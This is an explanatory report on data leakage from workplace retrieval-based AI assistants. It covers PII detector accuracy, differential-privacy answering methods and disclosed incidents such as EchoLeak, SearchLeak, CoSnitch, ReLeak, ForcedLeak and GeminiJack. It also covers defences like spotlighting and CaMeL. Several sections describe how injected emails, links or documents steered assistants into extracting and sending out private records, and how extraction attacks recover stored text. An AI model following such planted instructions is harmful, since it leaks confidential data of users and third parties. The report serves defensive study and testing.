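Presidio looks far better on identifiers with a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it and three commercial services on 1,773 scanned documents. Presidio found 97 per cent of the documents with a US Social Security number, Google's service 93 per cent, Amazon's 77 per cent and Microsoft Azure's 70 per cent. But the researchers recorded eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which none of the four tools could detect. The tools also did not distinguish a home address from an employer's. The researchers decided to mark up the documents by hand.

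Detection tools can miss sensitive details even when they have a fixed format. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio found none of 23 credit card numbers, although it has a rule for them. This may be because the rule rejects numbers with invalid check digits, which are common in invented test data.

Part of the disagreement between studies comes from the test data. Hsu and Berlin, at Cisco, relabelled two public collections according to one detailed definition. In five categories of the AI4Privacy collection, between 59 and 86 per cent of the positive examples were labelled only in the original version. For example, the original version labelled "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence asking someone to bring it, although the text didn't mention a passport. Two language models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and chose the new labels about 70 per cent of the time, so neither version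 is a perfect standard.

A company therefore can't compare detectors by the recall figures in their brochures. It should first decide which details count as sensitive, then test each detector on a few hundred of the company's own records.

### From error rates to leaks

A detector with 95 per cent recall can still miss an identifier in many answers that contain several. Suppose an answer contains five, such as a name, an address, a date of birth, a phone number and an account number. If misses are independent, the chance that the detector catches all five is 0.95 to the power 5, or about 77 per cent, which leaves about a 23 per cent chance that the answer exposes at least one.

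A detector's misses are rarely independent. If it fails on unfamiliar names, it will probably miss every such name in the answer. For an answer with five identifiers and 95 per cent recall for each, the chance of at least one leak is between 5 per cent, if the detector always misses all five together, and 25 per cent, if it never misses two at once. If misses were independent, recall would have to rise to about 99 per cent to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The company should therefore ask whether a supplier's recall figure refers to single identifiers or whole answers.

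False alarms matter too, because most answers are harmless. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are sensitive. If the check catches 95 per cent of the sensitive answers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, it flags 95 sensitive answers and 198 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sensitive answers | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless answers | 198 | 9,702 |

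The check raises 293 alarms in 10,000 answers, and only about a third of them are right. At 200 questions a day, 10,000 answers take 50 days, so the check would block about four harmless answers a day and let a sensitive one through every ten days. If a person reviews the alarms, the many false ones may make them careless.

Adding a second check reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first and the two make mistakes independently. If the company withholds an answer whenever either check flags it, it will miss about one sensitive answer in 400 but withhold about 392 harmless ones. If it withholds only answers that both checks flag, false alarms fall to about four, but it will miss about ten sensitive answers. Real detectors tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the gains would be smaller.

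Hsu and Berlin tuned the detectors they compared to limit false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, which seems better than relying on test collections full of personal data. At these settings, their own model had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons with the original labels and in 11 with their own labels. It has only 141 million parameters and ran two to ten times faster than the other detectors. They suggest scanning all text with a small model and sending only suspicious cases to a slower one. This saves money, but the slower model can't catch personal details in text that the small one fails to flag. OpenAI (2026) likewise presents its Privacy Filter as one component of a larger privacy system.

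### Recognising people from what remains

A detector could work perfectly and still leave enough information to identify someone. Suppose the Leeds office has 200 staff, of whom one in ten works part-time, one in eight is an engineer and one in ten joined in 2019. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of part-time engineers who joined in 2019 is 200 × 0.1 × 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.25, so an answer about "a part-time engineer who joined in 2019" probably describes one identifiable person.

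*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested anonymisation tools on texts generated from demographic statistics. The texts contained both direct identifiers, such as names, and indirect ones. After each tool masked the texts, a language model tried to infer personal attributes from what was left. Krčo and colleagues used its correct guesses to estimate how likely an attacker would be to single out the person in the US population. The tools varied widely in effectiveness, and even the best were far from perfect, particularly when direct identifiers appeared in unusual forms or indirect ones were revealing.

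A colleague usually needs fewer clues than a stranger to identify the person in a record. The clerk may remember who was absent in March or who left a meeting early for the hospital, but the software that checks the answer doesn't have this information. In a small office, the company may have to mask the name and also generalise the job, dates and working pattern, which may make the answer useless.

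Outside information also accumulates over time. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of how AI agents with web search identify people in anonymised text, points out that seemingly anonymous data can become identifiable after release. It also cites research in which models worked out identities during ordinary analysis without being told to. A file that the company masked safely two years ago may therefore need another check, especially if the company plans to share it externally.

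### Secrets in other words

Masking can also miss secrets that contain no identifiers. If a restricted plan calls for closing the Bristol office, the model might write that Bristol staff "should not expect to renew their lease". A pattern rule would find nothing in this sentence, and an entity recogniser would find only the name of a city.

A language-model checker has a better chance, but only if it is told what to protect. The company could give it the restricted facts to compare with the answer, but the checker would then need access to all the secrets. It might still miss approximations, which made up most of the remaining leaks in the clinical test by Srivastav and colleagues. Keeping the restricted plan out of the prompt is usually safer than looking for traces of it afterwards.

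### Facts assembled from several answers

An answer check normally looks at one answer at a time. Suppose the clerk may see office totals but not individual salaries. In March, the assistant reports that the engineering team in Leeds earns a total of £38,400 a month. In April, after one person has joined and nobody else's pay has changed, it reports £41,900. Neither answer mentions a person, but the difference reveals that the new employee earns £3,500 a month.

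Requiring a minimum group size would not help, since both groups may be large. The company could compare each new answer with all earlier ones, but two colleagues could ask one question each and combine the results. Someone who already knows every salary on the team except one needs only the team's total to work out the remaining salary.

Xu and colleagues describe automated methods that attackers can use to recover a store's contents by asking many questions. One uses no suspicious instructions, and another uses information already recovered to follow connections between records. Of the 56 papers on defences in their survey, only two mainly address attacks that work across many questions or records. Limiting the number of questions and watching for systematic ones would slow such an attack, but neither measure sets a definite limit on what an attacker can learn.

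### A limit on what answers reveal

Differential privacy does set such a limit by adding randomness, so that the system gives similar answers whether or not a particular record is in the store.

Formally, take two stores *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. A randomised system *M* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

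P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + *δ*

The number *ε* is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The number *δ* allows for some probability that the limit fails, so it should be tiny.

For the salary totals, the usual method is to add random noise with an average size equal to the largest amount one person could contribute, divided by *ε*. If nobody earns more than £10,000 a month and *ε* is 1, the noise is about £10,000 on average. This would hide the new employee's £3,500 but make the team's total useless. Differential privacy works best when many people contribute to the answer. On a company-wide total of £5 million, the same noise would be an error of about 0.2 per cent.

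*ε* limits how much one answer can reveal. Suppose a colleague thinks there is an even chance that the store contains a certain disciplinary letter. If we ignore *δ*, one answer could raise that probability to at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>).

| Privacy budget *ε* | Largest possible ratio *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> | Highest belief after one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
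| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Many RAG experiments use a privacy budget of about 10, at which the formal guarantee still allows an attacker to infer private information with near certainty. Actual leakage may be much lower because the guarantee covers the worst case, but the evidence for this comes from attack tests, not the proof.

### Writing an answer by vote

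DPVoteRAG applies differential privacy to written answers. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, describe how it works:

1. The system retrieves the most relevant documents, for example 50, and divides them at random among 50 voters, which are copies of the same language model.
2. Each voter reads the question, its one document and the answer so far, and proposes the next token.
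3. The system counts the votes, adds random noise to the counts and chooses the token with the highest result.
4. It adds this token to the answer and repeats the process until the answer is complete or the privacy budget runs out.

Dividing the documents among the voters protects them because each document reaches only one voter, so changing it can change only one vote. Suppose the question is why staff in Leeds usually go on reduced pay, and 41 voters propose "illness" while nine propose "childcare". Removing one letter might reduce "illness" to 40 votes, a difference the noise makes hard to detect. A diagnosis that appears in a single letter gets one vote and almost never wins.

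Every token uses up part of the budget. If each uses 2 out of a total of 10, simple addition allows five tokens. In one example, a user asks what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is. The system answers "The Great Gatsby is a" and stops before "novel".

Koga and colleagues therefore developed DPSparseVoteRAG. Before each vote, the system has the model generate the next token without any documents. If a noisy count shows that roughly half the voters or more also chose that token, the system keeps it and uses none of the budget set aside for votes. It holds a private vote only when the documents change the answer. In the example, the question already contains "Gatsby", so the system can save its budget for "novel".

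The table shows the share of questions each method answered correctly with its best settings, on 100 questions from each of two public collections. *δ* was 0.0001 in every case.

| Model and questions | Method | *ε* = 5 | *ε* = 10 | *ε* = 20 | *ε* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, Trivia | DPVoteRAG | 40% | 49% | 51% | 51% |
| OPT 1.3B, Trivia | DPSparseVoteRAG | 48% | 57% | 60% | 61% |
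| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | DPVoteRAG | 54% | 64% | 66% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | DPSparseVoteRAG | 72% | 80% | 83% | 87% |

DPSparseVoteRAG usually needed a privacy budget of at least 10 to beat the same model answering without documents. With a smaller budget, a company could often get equally good answers by turning retrieval off, which would also reveal nothing from its documents. At a budget of 10, a membership inference attack on medical conversations did no better than chance.

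Koga and colleagues used only questions with at least 20 relevant documents, because they expected private methods to fail when few documents contain the answer. This choice makes the method's results look better. The clerk's question about a named colleague depends on one or two letters, so the system would treat the answer as individual information that it should hide.

### Cheaper methods and their costs

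With 50 voters, the system runs the model about 50 times for every token. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) describes a method that needs less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The method compares the scores with and without each document, limits how far any one document can change them, and chooses the next token at random from the averaged result. It therefore uses no privacy budget on grammar and general knowledge. But the company needs access to the model's scores, which in practice usually means running an open model.

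*Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-KSA, a system that releases keywords instead of a whole answer. It writes 80 draft answers, each from a different document, and privately selects the words that most of them share. The model then answers using only the question and these keywords. With Llama 3.2 3B on Natural Questions, the F1 score was 21.7 without retrieval, 22.6 at a privacy budget of 2 and 25.2 at a budget of 8. At a budget of 1, the method generally did no better than answering without retrieval. Most correct answers in these tests had one to four tokens, so the approach may suit short factual questions better than explanations.

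Noise can also make retrieval harmful. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds it to the similarity scores that determine which documents the model receives. With one recent model, accuracy was about 5 to 6 per cent at privacy budgets of 1 and 10, compared with 26 per cent without retrieval, because the wrong documents misled the model. Another model reached 55.0 per cent, close to the 55.5 per cent of ordinary RAG, but only at a budget of 100, where the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

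A privacy budget of 10 may still stop known attacks. In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026), repeated questions about records from the European Court of Human Rights leaked data from an unprotected system at a rate of 38 per cent. With DPSparseVoteRAG, the rate was about 2 per cent for budgets up to 10 but 19 per cent at a budget of 20, so the company cannot assume that loosening the budget slightly will add only a little risk.

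### Paying for many answers

All the budgets above apply to one answer, and they add up across answers. Zhang (2026), who also worked on DPVoteRAG, shows in *From One Query to Many* that a hundred answers with a budget of 10 each have a total budget of up to 1,000, and that more careful calculation barely lowers this figure. At 200 questions a day, the invented company would reach that total in about half a day.

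*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget. A question uses some of the budget of only the documents whose relevance passes a threshold, and the system stops using a document when its budget is gone. In tests with 100 independent questions, this method with a total budget of 10 usually beat a model without retrieval. Applying DPSparseVoteRAG separately to each question needed a total budget of more than 1,000 for comparable answers.

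In the main tests, however, each document could contribute to only one answer. If the clerk asked two questions about the same absence policy, the relevant documents might no longer be available for the second. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the model its earlier private answers as sources, which uses no more of the budget. The company could also leave public documents, such as the staff handbook, outside the scheme. Letting each document contribute to five answers improved the results but made the total budget five times as large.

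Zhang describes another approach, DP-SynRAG, which uses its privacy budget once to write an artificial collection of documents that resembles the real one. Staff can then ask unlimited questions about the artificial documents, as long as the system never returns to the originals. But later answers can't draw on any fact that the artificial collection didn't preserve. Wu and colleagues tested a different generator of this kind and found that, in many cases, using its collection led to worse answers than using no documents at all, even at a budget of 200. They think the generator imitated the general style of the originals without keeping the facts.

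The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Most of these methods protect single documents, but an employee may have twenty letters in the store. Zhang calculates that a budget of 10 per document then becomes a budget of 200 for the person, which is a weaker guarantee. The company could merge each person's letters into one document, but the search would then retrieve the entire file at once.

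Showing sources breaks the guarantee altogether, because a reader who sees a retrieved letter knows that it is in the store, however much noise went into the written answer. Payroll staff would reasonably want to open the letter before changing anyone's pay, so differential privacy does not suit the clerk's work. It suits questions about patterns across hundreds of files better, such as the common reasons for long absences, especially when the people asking are not allowed to read the files.

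## Failures in deployed assistants

Researchers usually test one safeguard at a time, but commercial assistants run several together. Public reports since 2024 describe how records could still leak from these assistants. Most come from security companies that found a flaw, told the vendor and published an account after the fix. The reports are good evidence that a leak was possible, but they rarely show whether anyone stole records.

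### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

In a failure that involved no attacker, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in January 2026, even at companies with a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that should have prevented this.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324 on 3 February and blamed an error in its code, which affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by 24 February. It is unclear whether the error was new or as old as the rule.

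ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Users had written the emails themselves. Microsoft also admitted that Copilot should have excluded them.

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, accepts that the reply is technically true but considers it irrelevant, because the DLP rule limited what Copilot could process, regardless of what the user could read. Office365ITPros concedes that exposing someone's own drafts may matter less, but holds that "a policy is a policy".

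The objection seems right. If a client's contract forbids automated processing of its emails, the breach happens when Copilot processes one, no matter who sees the summary. Summaries can also spread further than the originals, because when an HR adviser pastes one into an ordinary document, the confidential label may not be copied with it.

Freestone complains more broadly that the labels, the DLP rule and the assistant all ran on Microsoft's platform, so customers had no independent check when it failed. His employer, Kiteworks, sells a separate control layer. Some customers noticed the fault before Microsoft announced it, but an independent log of what Copilot processed would have helped the others find out whether it affected them. According to Freestone, Britain's National Health Service flagged the problem internally, and Microsoft had not said how many organisations it affected. Neither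 he nor Microsoft reports a specific case of harm.

### Four flaws that let outsiders steer Copilot

Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers disclosed four sets of flaws that could have let an outsider take data from Copilot users. Microsoft has fixed all of them, and there are no known victims.

| Name and date of disclosure | How the outsider's instructions arrived | What failed | Fixed |
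|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email | Detection of injected instructions; removal of links | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link that the user clicked | Cleaning of the answer; limits on outside connections | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | A link that the user clicked | Control over which prompts run in a user's session | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | An email | Detection of injected instructions; network limits on code | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

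The security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how a single email could extract a company's data without anyone clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a link filter. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the data at risk included internal memos, strategy documents and personal identifiers, and that neither users nor administrators would have noticed the theft. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025), so customers were exposed for up to five months after Microsoft knew.

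Varonis, another security company, found SearchLeak in Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, an attacker could have reached whatever the signed-in user could open, including emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Login codes in the inbox were the most urgent targets because they often stay valid for several minutes. One safeguard cleaned the answer only after Copilot had finished writing it, but the browser displayed the text as it arrived. An answer check has to finish before the browser receives any part of the answer, even though this makes people wait longer. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as critical, not exploited and fully mitigated.

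CoSnitch affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer version, as United Nations University notes. It could still have exposed business data if people had connected work accounts. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) says Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, about eight months before the fix. An attacker could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps for later conversations. The instructions survived password changes and sign-outs, so users need to inspect the memory even after the vendor has fixed the flaw.

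The team that found EchoLeak now works for Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025. Cato Networks' *ReLeak* (2026) discloses three more ways to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each began with an unread email and got data out through a different Copilot ability: displaying images, creating files or running code. Microsoft's detector for injected instructions stopped none of them.

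Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the one involving code on 17 September, the one involving files on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November, so the fixes took about four to sixteen weeks. Microsoft made them on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

Severity scores are a poor guide to how much such flaws threaten confidentiality. CoSnitch scored 8.8 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5, although Microsoft gave both the same high rating for confidentiality and both needed one click and no account. CoSnitch scored higher only because Microsoft also rated its risk to the integrity and availability of data as high.

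The lack of known victims is reassuring but doesn't prove there were none. Sri Lanka CERT warns that theft through CoSnitch would have been hard to detect because it resembled legitimate use. Customers also depend on Microsoft to look for signs of misuse in its own systems. Besides these four flaws, Microsoft published a record of another information leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2026.

### Why the permission check passes

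Suppose an HR adviser at the invented company asks the assistant to compare job applicants. The search retrieves a CV in which an applicant has hidden instructions, and the model follows them as if the adviser had typed them. If the applicant's instructions lead the assistant to search for disciplinary letters, the permission filter works correctly and still allows the search, because it checks the adviser's login and the adviser may read those letters.

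Security researchers call a program in this position a "confused deputy": it has legitimate authority and uses it for someone who has none.

The applicant still needs a way to receive the data. Willison says such theft becomes possible whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a channel that can carry data out. EchoLeak, ReLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all involved these three elements. SearchLeak and CoSnitch were not strictly indirect prompt injection, because the instructions arrived in a link rather than in a retrieved document.

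How much an attacker can take depends partly on whether the assistant can search again. If it searches once per question, the model's context contains only the five retrieved chunks and the conversation so far. If the injected text can start more searches, the attacker may be able to reach everything the user can read, which would be 500 chunks for the payroll clerk in Leeds and perhaps all 10,000 for an HR director.

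Correcting oversharing therefore limits the damage from injected instructions as well as from curious colleagues. Varonis recommends tightening access so that Copilot indexes less content. Office365ITPros recommends a setting that hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. An HR director could also use an assistant with narrower access than their own login, and open the most sensitive files without the assistant.

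### Similar flaws at other vendors

In Infosecurity Magazine's article *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim's researchers said that EchoLeak exploited design flaws typical of retrieval-based assistants. Cases at other vendors support this, as Willison had already seen related attacks on about a dozen products by June 2025.

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported that Slack AI, which answers questions from workplace chats, could leak text from private channels. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace but no access to those channels. Slack's permissions worked as designed, because the assistant was searching on behalf of a user who had access. According to PromptArmor, Slack first replied that the assistant was meant to search public messages in channels a user had not joined. Slack then released a patch and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer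 data.

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce. An outsider could submit instructions through a public sales enquiry form, and the assistant could follow them when an employee later asked it a question. Salesforce had a list of approved web addresses that could receive data, but the registration of one had lapsed, and the researchers bought it. Such lists need regular review, as lists of approved readers do. Salesforce secured the address again and, from 8 September, stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

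Noma also found a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, which it disclosed in December 2025 as GeminiJack. A shared document, calendar invitation or email could steer an employee's search across the company's connected files. In response, Google changed how the product's search and language model work together. Noma demonstrated both flaws, but its reports do not show that criminals used either one.

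### Going around the assistant

An attacker who can reach private records directly can steal them without influencing the model. Attackers did this in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams owned by Salesloft. Drift held access tokens that let it read customers' Salesforce records without a person logging in. The attackers stole the tokens and used them to copy records from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

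Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text of customer support cases and replaced them all. Unlike the Copilot reports, this was a confirmed theft. Checks on prompts and answers could not have stopped it because nobody asked the assistant a question.

A case in March 2026 is more similar to the invented company's system. The security company CodeWall reported that its AI agent got into the database behind Lilli, an assistant the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, in two hours. The agent entered through a faulty web interface that did not require a login. CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages and 3.68 million document chunks that the agent could access. The agent could also have changed the assistant's standing instructions, and so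 changed the answers staff received.

McKinsey said it fixed the fault within hours. It also said that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed confidential client information. CodeWall's figures therefore measure how much data was exposed, whether or not anyone read it.

Encryption with a key stored elsewhere could have protected the messages and chunks in McKinsey's database. It would not have helped Drift's customers, because Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens and returned readable records. To protect such connections, a company has to limit what each token can read, replace tokens regularly and watch for unusually large downloads.

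### Separating outside text from instructions

Reddy and Gujral recommend several defences after EchoLeak, including separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, stricter limits on outgoing connections, and access rules that depend on where data came from.

One way to separate the text is to mark it. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft altered outside text consistently, for example by putting a special character between its words, and told the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. In their tests on GPT models, the attack success rate fell from more than 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

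Emails cost nothing to send, so even at a 2 per cent success rate, an attacker who sent 35 would probably succeed at least once if the attempts were independent. Attackers can also adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, including spotlighting. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12. Marking outside text and training detectors are still worthwhile against careless attackers, but a company should expect a determined attacker to get through.

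Keeping outside text away from private records is more dependable. The invented company could put CVs in their own index and have the assistant search either CVs or personnel files for a given question, but never both. Hidden instructions in a CV could then expose other applicants' CVs but not a disciplinary letter. The restriction has to cover the whole conversation, because earlier messages may still contain text from a CV. The HR adviser could no longer compare an applicant with current staff in one question, but that seems acceptable.

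This works less well for email, where outside text and confidential replies often share a thread. The company could exclude messages from unknown senders, but an attacker might write from a supplier's hacked account.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach lets the assistant use outside text but controls what it can do afterwards. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL that does this. Suppose the HR adviser asks it to email an applicant the interview date from the hiring panel's notes:

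1. A model that sees only the adviser's request writes a short program to find the notes, extract the date and send the email.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the date. It has no ability to search or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks that the applicant may read everything in it.

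Instructions hidden in a document cannot add a search for disciplinary letters, because the model that wrote the program never received the document. They could make the second model extract the wrong date. But if a disciplinary letter entered the email, the last check would block it, as long as the letter's permissions were correct.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. It also needed nearly three times as many tokens, which raises the cost of each request.

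This is stronger evidence than a low attack rate, because the protection comes from how the software limits the models and does not depend on recognising an attack. But the guarantee covers only the actions and data flows that the rules describe. Someone has to write those rules, and if the software asks for approval too often, people may start approving everything. CaMeL also can't stop a planted document from making a summary false. AgentDojo's tasks are simulated, so the drop on a company's own work could be larger or smaller than seven points.

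### Closing the ways out

The easiest defence for a question-answering system is probably to remove its outgoing channels. The payroll assistant needs to show text, but it doesn't need to load images from the web, run code or contact outside servers. The application can display the answer as plain text and build links to source documents itself from the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, so the model can't control where a link leads.

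Preventing leaks gets harder as vendors add features. Faisal describes how, in the year after EchoLeak, Copilot's abilities to display images, write files and run code each became another way for data to leave. Lists of approved destinations also failed. Salesforce's list contained a lapsed address, and the limits that SearchLeak got around allowed connections to a Microsoft service that could contact outside servers. A company should therefore check whether each approved service can pass data on, and switch off any feature its staff do not need.

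The company has to keep some channels open, including draft replies to applicants. A draft can contain confidential text, and an HR adviser in a hurry may not notice one extra sentence before sending it. The company still needs the recipient check that Bhatt and colleagues propose for such drafts.

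## Testing for leakage before and after launch

Testing would reveal many of the faults described in earlier sections, such as a wrong permission or a shared cache. The invented company should therefore test the whole system, with every safeguard switched on, before staff use it. It should use made-up records where it can, because a failed test shows the tester information the system should have hidden.

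It makes sense to begin with tests that are easy to run and have clear results: asking the same questions under different roles, planting dummy records and withdrawing permissions. Extraction and membership tests take more skill. Checks of logs and caches come last, because the earlier tests will have left text there to search for.

### What to count

| Measure | What the company counts | Out of |
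|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Tests in which restricted information got out | All tests that asked for restricted information |
| Share of the store recovered | Different chunks whose contents the answers revealed | All chunks in the store |
| Membership accuracy | Correct guesses about whether a record is in the store | All guesses |
| Wrongful refusals | Permitted questions that the system refused | All permitted questions |
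| Answer quality | Permitted questions answered correctly and completely | All permitted questions |

Suppose the company asks 300 forbidden questions and 700 permitted ones, and six of the forbidden ones leak. The violation rate is 6 out of 300, or 2 per cent. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 0.6 per cent and make the system look safer than it is. The company should also count violations separately for prompts and answers.

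The last two measures show how much the safeguards impair the system, provided the company takes them with the safeguards both on and off. Liu and colleagues cite a defence that reduced copying by dropping some retrieved passages, but the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.39 to 0.13.

Published evaluations often measure something other than leakage. Only 21 of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed mainly measured whether protected content leaked.

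### The same question under different roles

In a role-pair test, the tester asks the same question as two users, only one of whom is allowed to know the answer. At the invented company, the HR adviser should learn why a colleague is on reduced pay, but the payroll clerk should not. If neither of them gets the diagnosis, the search may have missed the letter, so the test doesn't show that the system would keep the diagnosis from the clerk.

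With 24 roles, there are 552 ordered pairs (24 × 23). Software can test each pair with a record that the first role may read and the second may not, if such a record exists. Similar roles, such as payroll in Leeds and payroll in Bristol, need extra tests because a wrong label is easy to overlook. Some test questions should ask about records that do not exist, to check that a clerk gets the same reply as for a hidden record.

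The tests should include languages other than English if staff use them. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that blocked extraction attempts in English but let 7.5 per cent through in Arabic and 17.5 per cent in Swahili.

Attackers can also use follow-up questions to extract private facts. In an experiment, Liu and colleagues added a check that stopped the system from copying any run of 20 tokens from a protected document. An attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B. A tester who searched the answers only for copied sentences would have found no leaks.

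### Records that must never appear

A dummy record describes a made-up person or event. Suppose the company adds a medical letter about a made-up employee with an unusual name and illness, and lets only one test account read it. If the name or the illness appears in anyone else's answer, the system has leaked. Nobody has to judge whether the information was sensitive or whether the model could have known it from elsewhere.

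The letter should resemble real ones, or ordinary questions will never match it. The test account should be able to retrieve it, to confirm that the index contains it. The company can plant dummy records where it expects mistakes: a file without a permission label, a public document with a confidential appendix, or a letter that a knowledge graph links to a permitted one. It also has to exclude the invented employees from headcounts and pay totals.

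Security engineers call such planted markers canaries. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) presents CanaryRAG, a defence that uses them to detect extraction while the system is running. In tests on three assistants and two attacks, it cut the text recovered by about 96 per cent on average, even though the attacker knew each assistant's subject. Dummy records in the company's store could raise a similar alarm after launch, but only if a leak involved one of them.

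### After a permission is withdrawn

To test how quickly permission changes take effect, an administrator moves a test account from Leeds payroll to Bristol payroll. Software then submits the same question about Leeds every minute and logs when the last Leeds record appears. The result shows whether the company meets any time limit it has promised, such as five minutes.

The tester should also reopen an old conversation, repeat a question whose answer may be cached, and follow a link to a source document, because each of these may skip a new search.

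The company should test deletion separately by deleting a dummy record and then looking for it in the index, the backups and any copy that a supplier keeps. If it also tries to reconstruct the text from a leftover embedding, it should compare the result with the same attack on unprotected data. Liu and colleagues point to the clinical notes in *Ghost Vectors*, where the attack scored 0.009 out of 1 with no defence. A low score with a defence would therefore have shown only that the attack was weak. For the same reason, the company should first run every attack in this section with the safeguard switched off to check that the attack works.

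### How much of a store questions can recover

In 2024, research groups led by Shenglai Zeng, Zhenting Qi and Stav Cohen showed that an instruction added to a question could make a model copy out the passages it had just retrieved. Zeng's group tested older models, such as GPT-3.5, on company emails and medical conversations. By December, *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) had automated the process, using a freely available model to keep choosing new questions that would extract as much of the stored text as possible.

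*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks on newer models. Each attack used 200 questions on each of four collections. The main score is the number of different chunks leaked divided by the maximum possible, which is the number of questions times the number of chunks retrieved per question. The table shows results for two of the attacks on the Enron emails. RAG-Thief forms its next question by continuing from text it has already recovered.

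| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 88.3% | 83.2% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief | 44.4% | 3.3% | 64.4% |

A company that tests against only one attack could easily draw the wrong conclusion, and a good result could no longer hold after a change of model. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, because they also followed the attacker's instructions. Newer models may be better at obeying permission rules in a prompt and still be easier to trick into revealing stored records.

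The score is roughly the product of two rates. In the *Pirates* attack on GPT-5.1, new chunks filled 85.7 per cent of the available places, and 99.0 per cent of questions made the model copy something. Multiplying these gives 84.8 per cent, close to the measured score of 83.2 per cent. The company can therefore reduce leakage by limiting what an attacker retrieves or by stopping the model from repeating it, and should measure the two rates separately.

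These attacks contain instructions that a filter can recognise. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents IKEA, an attack without such instructions. It sends questions that an ordinary user might ask and uses earlier answers to choose each new subject. It requires only the general subject of the store, which Wang and colleagues show it can usually infer. In their tests, a combination of an intent detector, a keyword filter and a defensive instruction completely stopped three older attacks but hardly affected IKEA.

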